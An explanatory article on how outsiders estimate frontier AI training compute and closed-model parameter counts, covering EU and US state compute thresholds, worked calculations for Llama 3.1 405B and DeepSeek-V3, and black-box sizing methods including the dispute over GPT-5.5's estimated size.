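# Estimating frontier AI training compute from outside the developer

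## What is training compute, and why estimate it from outside?

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs take more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers often used to publish the total, or enough detail to calculate it. Most of the leading companies have stopped, in the same years that lawmakers began to attach legal duties to the number. Outsiders must now estimate it from what a developer cannot easily hide: how its models behave, what it spends, how many chips it buys and how much electricity its buildings use.

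### What happens in a training run

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the model's output is noise at first. The developer then feeds in text that a program has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token the model predicts what comes next. Software works out how much each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly. After trillions of tokens, the model can write sentences and working code. This process is called a training run, and for a big model it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months.

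Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies that provide AI models gives examples of small, unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has only 600 million parameters but took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

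These quantities are easier to picture in terms of chips and time. The same annex gives the peak speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI training, as 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs reach only a fraction of peak speed, called their utilisation. At 50 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take a little over three weeks.

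Training comes in two phases. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model learns to predict text, as above. In post-training the developer shapes what the model does with that ability, for example by setting it maths problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct ones. Unless the text says otherwise, "training compute" here means both phases together. (Regulators and researchers disagree about what else belongs in the sum, such as the compute that goes into generating artificial training text.)

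Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. *Estimation*, the methods page of the research institute Epoch AI, gives a rule of thumb that comes to about two FLOP per parameter for each token. By that rule, the 3.8-billion-parameter model uses under 8 trillion FLOP for a 1,000-token reply, and it would have to write about ten billion such replies to use as much compute as its training did. A popular service can reach that total, and it can use the same kind of chip for inference as for training, which makes it harder for outsiders to estimate training compute by counting chips.

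### Why people use the total

For years, total training compute predicted a model's ability fairly well, because more compute meant a larger model trained on more text, which did better on most tests. The link is looser now. According to a post that Epoch AI wrote jointly with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since found that post-training can improve ability a great deal with little compute. The post compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built on top of it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1-high scored 77. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though o1-high also spends longer on each answer. A simple sum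 counts a FLOP of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pre-training, but on this evidence their effects on ability are far from equal.

The post still treats total compute as useful for picking out which models deserve a closer look. A developer roughly settles its compute budget before training starts, whereas a model's capabilities can be tested only once it exists. An auditor can check the compute figure afterwards, and it can be compared across companies.

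Training compute varies by many orders of magnitude, so estimators state their errors as ratios. If an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is accurate to within a factor of 3, the true value is between 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades: "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) and "Speculative" (within a factor of 31). These are 90 per cent intervals, so about one true value in ten should fall outside the range, even for "Confident" estimates.

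### The laws that depend on it

European Union regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and class it as a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that the model poses no systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, regulators have been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

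Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, traces the figure to the technology of 2023. The article reports that experts and EU governments have pressed for an update, but that the European Commission has not committed to one. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but its *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives the same figure.

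The American state laws set a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. DLA Piper (2025) traces the number to the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, which the federal government has since rescinded. New York has a similar law, and the governor of Illinois signed one on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. The federal executive order on a voluntary regime for "frontier models", by contrast, contains no compute figure and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations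 on Frontier AI Systems*.

All the statutory thresholds rely on the developer's own estimate of its compute. A provider in the EU may use any estimation method, as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. The provider gives the supporting documents to the EU's AI Office on request, and the public does not see them. California requires less. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists what a developer must publish about a new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and for the larger companies a summary of their risk assessments, but the list does not include training compute.

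Illinois requires the developers its law covers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the older laws' reliance on documents that developers write themselves. But a developer that wrongly puts its model at 9 × 10^25 operations, and has no other model above the law's threshold, would have no reason to hire an auditor, because it would not think the law covered it.

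On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that providers can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. The threat of a fine works only if somebody can tell that a reply is misleading. California's legislature seems to have had the same concern. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027, and the reviewers must consider whether "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify who is covered.

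The number of models to estimate is also growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of April 2025, two of which exceeded 10^26. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

Proposals for international agreements on AI often include a cap or a licensing requirement that applies above some number of FLOP. Governments are nowhere near signing such an agreement. The closest effort is an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU backs, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If such efforts ever led to a treaty with a FLOP limit, states would have to declare their own training runs and computing capacity, and foreign regulators could not simply demand the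 records.

### How the figures disappeared

"Attention Is All You Need", published in 2017 by a group mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, the design on which nearly all language models now rest. The paper gave the size of each batch of text and the number of training steps, from which Epoch AI could calculate a total of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI's 2020 blog post on ImageGPT, an image model, gave the chip type and the chip-time, roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100. Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP from these by assuming a number format and a utilisation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, from the same year, gave the total directly, as about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

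OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI has a figure for GPT-4's training compute, but it depends on second-hand reporting about the hardware and the length of the run, and Epoch uses it as its example of a "Speculative" estimate. Epoch's figure for xAI's Grok-3 (February 2025), the first model in its database above 10^26 FLOP, is also an estimate.

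Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable new models from 2023, only 44 of which have a compute value in the database. Some of those values are Epoch AI's own estimates, so developers must have published totals for fewer than 44. But since 2010 the number of models with a compute value has grown by 18 per cent a year, compared with 12 per cent for notable models, so the database has become more complete over the long run. The companies that withhold compute figures seem to be mainly those at the frontier. Some companies further back still disclose them, and for two of its eight small examples the Commission could take the chip-hours from the developers' model cards, the short data sheets that accompany a release.

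### Two routes to an estimate

Someone with full access to a developer's records can calculate training compute in two ways. They can count the operations that the model's size and training data required, or the operations that the chips performed in the time they ran. Outsiders use the same two methods but have to guess the figures they would otherwise take from the records.

The model route estimates training compute from the model itself. An outsider tries to infer how many parameters a closed model has and how much text it was trained on, or compares its test scores with those of models whose training compute is public. This is difficult because outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, which was not built to reveal these details.

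The hardware route starts from chips and uses evidence such as sales figures, company accounts, power connections, and satellite photographs of large buildings. Infrastructure on this scale is hard to hide, but it gives little indication of how the chips are used. Developers also use them for inference and for experiments that never become products. To estimate the share used for released models, Kumar and Manning assume that training models for public release takes 40 per cent of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after. They take that split from an earlier forecast, and nobody outside the companies has a good way to measure it.

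### How accurate is accurate enough?

Whether an outside estimate is useful depends on what it is for, and people who argue about this often have different purposes in mind.

Some people only want to know roughly how large a training run was, to follow trends or make forecasts. For them, a factor of 3 is a small error. According to the figures Kumar and Manning cite, the compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At that rate, an error of a factor of 3 is equivalent to misdating a model by eight or nine months, and a factor of 10 to misdating it by about a year and a half.

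A regulator who wants to know whether a training run crossed a legal threshold needs an estimate whose error is smaller than its distance from the threshold. An estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP puts a model over the European threshold of 10^25 even if the estimate is rated "Speculative", because dividing it by 31 still leaves 1.6 × 10^25. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 that is accurate to within a factor of 3 also puts a model over the European threshold, but the model could still be under California's threshold of 10^26, since the true value could be as low as 7 × 10^25. As leading developers move further past the thresholds, their models become easier to classify, and the uncertain cases are models from smaller companies close to a threshold.

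Showing that a declaration is false is harder, because the estimate's error has to be smaller than the gap between the declared and true figures, which may be small. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and declares 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. The true figure is 1.7 times the declared one, so an outside estimate accurate to within a factor of 3 would be compatible with the declaration even if it matched the true value exactly. The developer could also point out that the EU tolerates a 30 per cent error from honest providers. If a developer instead declared 10^25 FLOP after a run of 10^27, the same factor-of-3 estimate would rule the declaration out, and the gap would be too large to be an honest mistake.

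## How is a run's compute calculated when the facts are known?

The formulas for training compute are approximations, so they produce some error even when every input is known. An outsider's guesses about the inputs are a further source of error. Two models can be used to gauge the formulas' own error because their developers published almost every number in the calculation. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the parameters and count them.

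### From the model

A language model consists mostly of large tables of parameters, and a chip uses nearly all of them the same way. It multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two floating-point operations (FLOP). The chip does this once for every parameter the model uses, so predicting a token (the "forward pass") takes about two FLOP per parameter.

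Learning from the prediction costs twice as much. The software works backwards through the model's layers from the error, and at each layer it needs two results. It has to know how the error would change if the layer's input changed, because the layer before needs that for its own calculation. It also has to know how the error would change if each parameter changed, because that determines the adjustment. Each result takes roughly one more multiplication and one more addition per parameter. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the company's research team, lists the same three steps, one forward and two backward, for the basic layer of the model. At two operations each they add up to six:

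training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A run's compute is easy to miscalculate because some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI counts them as two, to match the way chip makers usually state chip speed.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives the inputs for Llama. The model has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the paper's stated total.

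DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 671 billion parameters are in groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few experts in each layer (8 out of 256, plus one that every token uses), so only 37 billion parameters are active per token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would make DeepSeek-V3 look like the larger run.

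The European Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so the provider of a mixture-of-experts model has to adapt it or use another method. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that compute is difficult to count for complex designs and that standard methods are needed.

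### From the chips

The second formula starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during the run, the analyst calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. Chip count and running time enter the formula only as a product, so a developer can publish a single figure in chip-hours without saying how many chips it used.

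Meta's model card reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, so those hours could have yielded at most 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The model formula gives a training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 35 per cent of that maximum.

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with American export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek paper, reports that Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips and of 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use. The 16-bit peak should therefore be the same as the H100's, and at that speed the reported hours could have yielded 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model formula's total is 33 per cent of that.

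| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Total from the model formula | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.788 million (H800) |
| Total if the chips had run at 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Implied utilisation | 35% | 33% |

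Both results fall within the 30 to 50 per cent range that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs. That is reassuring, but the utilisation in the last row comes from dividing one formula's result by the other's, so it cannot show that the two formulas agree. Testing that requires a utilisation figure from another source.

Meta's engineers measured 41 per cent utilisation on 16,384 chips, the largest set-up they used. At that rate, the reported chip-hours would produce 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 per cent more than the model formula gives. Lost time probably explains the difference. At the measured speed, 16,384 chips would have needed about 67 days for the run, but the hours on the model card amount to 78 days on that many chips. Meta's paper lists more than 400 interruptions, mostly from faulty hardware, and after each one training had to restart from the last saved copy of the model.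 Some of the hours may also belong to post-training.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report that training reached about 39 or 44 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, depending on how they count the operations. With the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek assigns to pre-training, the chip formula gives 3.7 × 10^24 or 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 13 or 27 per cent above the model formula's result.

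The comparison is also a rough check on whether a developer's figures are honest. If DeepSeek had claimed 400,000 pre-training chip-hours for the same model and text, the implied utilisation would have exceeded 100 per cent, which is impossible. This holds even at the chips' 8-bit peak speed, which is twice the 16-bit one. But a developer that understated its token count and chip-hours in the same proportion would pass. Outsiders can count DeepSeek's parameters in the published files, but they must rely on the company for the token count and the hours. The company says the hours exclude earlier research and test runs. How many chips it owns in total is a separate and disputed question.

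### What full disclosure leaves uncertain

**Utilisation** is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or results from other chips, and engineers can reduce this waiting but not remove it. Meta measured utilisation of 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384, and 38 per cent on 16,384 when it trained the model on much longer stretches of text. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to move data, because the H800 has slower links between chips.

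If the chip-hours are known exactly but utilisation is known only to be between 30 and 50 per cent, assuming 39 per cent gives a compute estimate within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it can, because that method does not require a guess about utilisation.

**Number format.** Storing numbers in fewer bits makes them less precise but lets a chip do more operations per second. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit, so the choice of format alone changes the chip formula's result by a factor of 2.

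DeepSeek-V3 shows how this goes wrong. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8-bit format and kept the more sensitive steps, such as those that relate tokens to one another, in 16 or 32 bits. An outsider who knew this might reasonably multiply the 8-bit peak by a typical utilisation of 40 per cent. For the pre-training hours that gives 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.3 times the figure from the model formula. The model formula's total is only about 17 per cent of what the chips could have performed at the 8-bit peak. The 8-bit format "theoretically doubles" the speed of the calculation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, but DeepSeek achieved no higher a share of the 16-bit peak than Meta did. Moving data between chips presumably offset most of the gain.

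The uncertainty is larger for older and less well documented models. According to Epoch AI, MedBERT was trained for a week on a single V100 chip, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Depending on those two facts, the total could change by a factor of 4.

Recomputation adds operations that the model formula does not count. A chip needs the intermediate results of the forward pass again during the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and have the chip calculate them a second time. Repeating the whole forward pass once would take eight operations per parameter instead of six, a third more.

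This kind of recomputation had little effect on either model. Meta trained Llama on sequences of 8,000 tokens without it, and DeepSeek repeated only a few steps that take little compute. But the difference between operations counted and operations performed would matter a great deal to an inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a scheme called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check it, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden training run.

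Suppose that under such a scheme a developer declares 10^25 FLOP, and the inspectors find that its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Repeating the forward pass once would explain a total of about 1.3 × 10^25. The developer would have to explain the rest, perhaps by showing how much work its chips redid after crashes. Its declaration might still be true, because the developer counted the operations that the model's training required and the inspectors counted everything the chips did. States that wanted to limit training compute would have to agree in advance which of the two numbers to declare.

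The model formula assumes the same compute for every token, but the work per token grows with the length of the text, because a step called attention relates each token to the others in the same stretch. For Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one stretch of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 trillion per token. The formula gives 2.43 trillion, 8 per cent less. Epoch AI's more detailed expression for an attention layer, applied to Llama's 126 layers, gives about 0.2 trillion FLOP per token for the work the formula omits, which explains nearly all of the gap.

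For DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion FLOP per token at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, against 222 billion from the formula. With these fuller counts, the totals rise to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama and 3.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. Zhao and colleagues also count 2.45 trillion FLOP per token for Llama at the same length. Specialists' counts for the same published model can therefore differ by 8 per cent, partly because they assume different sequence lengths.

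The formula gives far too low a figure for training on much longer texts. After pre-training, DeepSeek taught its model to handle long documents by training it briefly on stretches of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes in the report imply that this stage used about 126 billion tokens, under 1 per cent of the pre-training text, but it took 119,000 chip-hours, more than 4 per cent of the pre-training time. Each token took about five times as much chip time as in pre-training. This hardly changes the total for DeepSeek-V3, but the formula could greatly underestimate the total for a developer that did a large part of its training on long texts.

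### The margin that the European Commission allows

Under the Commission's guidelines for AI providers, providers may use either formula. They count every operation equally regardless of number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and they may leave out recomputation. The 30 per cent margin applies to the reported figure. The Commission allows it because exact figures can be hard to get, for example when a provider has to estimate compute before training ends. In return, the Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

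A provider with good records should be able to estimate compute to within 30 per cent. For Llama and DeepSeek-V3, nearly all the fuller counts and chip-based checks came within 20 per cent of the simple formula's result, and the furthest was 27 per cent above it. The 30 per cent margin is harder to meet for someone who has to borrow a utilisation figure. In one of the Commission's examples, a small model took 370,000 H100-hours, and the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If utilisation were 35 per cent, as implied for Llama, the true total would be about 30 per cent lower, so the assumption alone would use up the margin. At 30 per cent utilisation, it would be 40 per cent lower.

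The margin also makes it harder to tell whether a run has crossed the legal threshold. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25. Even an exactly correct outside estimate would not show that the provider had broken the accuracy rule.

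## How many parameters does a closed model have?

The model formula requires the number of active parameters, but a closed model has no public files from which to count them. Customers see only the text of the answers, the price, the time each answer takes and, with some providers, a probability for each token. Researchers have tried to estimate the model's size from all of these.

### Price and speed

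To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory and multiply by each of them. A model with twice as many active parameters needs roughly twice as much reading and arithmetic per token. On the same chips, a larger model is therefore slower and costs more to run, and providers usually pass the cost on. To estimate a model's size, analysts take its price per million tokens or its speed in tokens per second, assume a type of chip, and calculate how large a model would explain the figure. This method is called inference economics.

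Estimates of a model's size from its price are weak because they depend on the assumed profit margin. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens, running the model costs $5 per million at a 50 per cent margin and $2 at an 80 per cent margin. These two assumptions give sizes that differ by a factor of 2.5.

Batching causes a similar problem. A chip can read the parameters from memory once and use them for many customers' requests, so a provider that uses large batches can sell the same model more cheaply, though each customer waits longer. Newer chips also lower the cost per token, as does storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16.

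Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the error of such estimates at a factor of 2 or more, and attributes it to hardware, batching, number formats and serving software, none of which a customer can see. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, also considers them unreliable because they depend heavily on guesses about hardware and pricing. The errors multiply, so if an analyst is wrong by a factor of 1.5 about each of the profit margin, the batch size and the chip, all in the same direction, the size estimate is off by a factor of about 3.4.

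### Output probabilities

At each step a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 entries or more, and converts the scores into probabilities. The last stage of calculating the scores is to multiply a list of numbers, which represents the text so far, by a fixed table. The length of the list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model in the same family as the 405B model, has a width of 4,096.

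The width limits how much the scores can vary. If a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 100,000, every list of 100,000 scores it produces is a weighted sum of the same two columns of the table. Once an outsider has the scores for two different prompts, the scores for any other prompt will be a weighted sum of those two lists. A matrix with one row of scores per prompt therefore has a rank (its number of independent rows) of 2. With a real model, the outsider collects rows until new ones are no longer independent of the earlier ones. The number of independent rows is then the width.

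In 2024 two groups of researchers, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, independently showed that this works on commercial services. They used a feature that let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token, and reconstructed the full list of scores from the resulting shifts in the visible probabilities. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most providers have since withdrawn the feature, perhaps in response, and now reveal only the probability of the token the model produced.

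NightVision, Ellis and colleagues' method, needs only that one probability. The researchers submit each prompt many times to sample a wide range of tokens, then keep the tokens that have appeared for a large group of prompts. This gives a smaller matrix whose rank has the same limit. On 32 open-weight models, their width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average, and by 9 per cent for mixture-of-experts models. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10 per cent for 12.

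The width alone does not give the size, because a model also has a number of layers. For that the researchers use response times. The time a chip takes to read a very long prompt grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length. They fit this relation to timings from open-weight models and solve it for the layers of the model under test. For a dense model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the total then follows:

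parameters ≈ 2 × vocabulary × width + 13 × layers × width²

A width of 4,096, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 give 8 billion parameters, which is correct for that model. The calculation squares the width, so a small error in the width could cause a larger error in the parameter count. But overestimating the width also leads to underestimating the number of layers, which cancels part of the error.

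For models above 3 billion parameters, estimates of the parameter count were wrong by about 53 per cent on average, assuming the outsider knows the width exactly. When the researchers used their own estimate of the width, the average error was about 65 per cent. If an estimate is 65 per cent too low, the model has about 2.9 times as many parameters as estimated. For smaller models, the error often exceeded 100 per cent.

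A closed frontier model would be a harder target than any of the test models. The largest test model had 30 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them all on machines they controlled. They looked up a model's internal proportions when they had an entry for it, which an outsider could not do for a closed model. One family, Qwen 3.5, needed a different timing relation from the rest. The researchers say they have not tested the timing method on deployed mixture-of-experts models, and many people believe most closed frontier models are of that type.

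The method also costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 technique. It takes more than 2 × 10^11 tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10^11. The median is about a fortieth of the text on which Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, and would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. A wider model needs a larger matrix and so more tokens. If the budget runs out too early, the method gives only a lower limit on the width, as happened with Llama 3.1 8B.

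### Rare facts

Li's method uses only the text of a model's answers. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to size because developers keep finding ways to fit more skill into the same number of parameters. Open-weight models of a given size have improved by about 2 percentage points a month on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Knowledge of obscure facts is a better guide because a model cannot work out, for example, the year in which a small museum opened, so the answer has to be stored in its parameters.

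Li cites studies estimating that a language model can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a founding year that could plausibly be any of about 500 years takes 9 bits, or between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters. Counting everything a model has stored is impossible, so the method samples increasingly obscure facts and measures how obscure they can get before the model no longer knows them.

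The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. An AI model wrote most of the easy ones, such as who designed the Sydney Opera House. Most of the hard ones come from the public database Wikidata or from records of computer scientists' publications. One question in the hardest tier asks which body of water a minor Russian river flows into. To sort the questions, Li used six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and the last tier holds the questions all six got wrong. Another AI model marks the answers, and the final score is the average of the seven tier scores.

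Li then gave the test to open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The score rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the size:

score (%) ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in parameter count adds about 16 points to the score. To estimate a closed model's size, an outsider solves the line's equation for the parameter count. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 82.6 per cent, so the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count in billions is (82.6 − 24.2) ÷ 15.9, or 3.67, which gives about 4,700 billion parameters.

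The line works for new models only if developers have not learned to store facts more compactly. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

To measure the error, Li removed each of the 93 calibration models in turn, fitted the line to the rest and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of 2 for 72 per cent of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86 per cent. The 90 per cent interval is a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. That interval is slightly too wide for Epoch AI's "Confident" grade.

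Some errors were much larger. The method put a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia at about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. The error figures also don't cover a few open-weight models that Li excluded from the 93 because they refused too many questions or because post-training had damaged their recall. An outsider cannot tell whether a closed model would have been excluded too.

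The same parameters can produce very different scores. Developers often offer one model in two modes, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the score of the largest calibration model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 17.3 points, equivalent to a twelvefold difference in size on Li's line. Most models' scores changed far less, and the average gain over 30 pairs was 2.3 points.

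The test can still show when a high price doesn't mean a much larger model. Nikolić left OpenAI's "Pro" models out of the other study because they cost too much to query, and their price might suggest that they are very large. On Li's test, three of the four Pro models scored within 1.2 points of their ordinary versions, which corresponds to a size only 1.1 to 1.2 times larger. The higher price probably pays for longer computation on each answer.

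### The argument over GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly on social media. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan then corrected how the test scored wrong answers, removed ambiguous questions, and reran the published code, which gave about 1.5 trillion.

In the original scoring, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. A model that guessed wrong on most questions in a hard tier would get a negative average there. According to the paper, negative averages were kept, but the code replaced them with zero.

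This floor mainly changes the scores of small models, but it has a large effect on the size estimates for the biggest ones. Small models tend to give a wrong answer where a larger one gives a right answer or declines, so the floor raises their scores the most and flattens the calibration line. Li's revised paper finds that, at the original penalty of one point, a tenfold increase in size adds 16.5 points with the floor and 29.5 without it. A model that scores 16.5 points more than another is therefore estimated to be ten times larger with the floor, but only 3.6 times larger without it. In the revised data, the floor alone raises the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 1.5 to 4.9 trillion parameters.

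Removing the floor made the code match the paper but made the method worse at predicting sizes that are public. The 90 per cent interval widened from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 5.4. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the floor, but a good fit to models of known size does not show that the line holds for GPT-5.5, which seems to be larger than any of them.

Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions, about 9 per cent of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about a researcher who shared a name with others in the records, and some had more than one defensible answer. Oxford University's founding, for example, could be dated to 1096, when there is evidence of teaching, or to 1248, when it received a royal charter. Most of the faulty questions were in the hard tiers, which are the most useful for telling the largest models apart. Even so, they seem to have affected the estimates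 less than the floor did. When Li later removed 89 questions after a similar check, the estimates for frontier models changed by less than 5 per cent.

Sturgeon and Chan did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size, and their 90 per cent interval ran from about 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They presented the sixfold drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices, and the author agreed. He replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days and that nobody else had reviewed the work before he posted it. He had chosen the scoring settings that best fitted the open-weight models, and he reported that other reasonable settings gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. He wrote that he should have published a range and that the method could not yet reliably size closed models.

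Li's revision removes the penalty for wrong answers. The score is now essentially the share of questions the model gets right, which can't be negative, so a floor no longer matters. Li prefers this rule because it leaves nothing to adjust, although a small penalty with a floor would fit the open-weight models slightly better.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Scoring of wrong answers | Parameters | 90% interval |
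|---|---|---|---|
| First version, April 2026 | Lose a point, with a floor at zero | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan | Lose a point, no floor | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Revised version | No penalty | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The revised interval starts at about 1.5 trillion parameters and includes 9.7 trillion, so it rules out neither of the earlier figures. OpenAI has not published the actual number.

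The largest estimates are the least certain. Each extra point on the test raises the estimated parameter count by about 16 per cent, so five extra points roughly double it. The largest calibration model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the next largest have about 1 trillion. Estimates above 1.6 trillion extrapolate beyond the data, and Li warns that the true uncertainty there is greater than a factor of 3.2.

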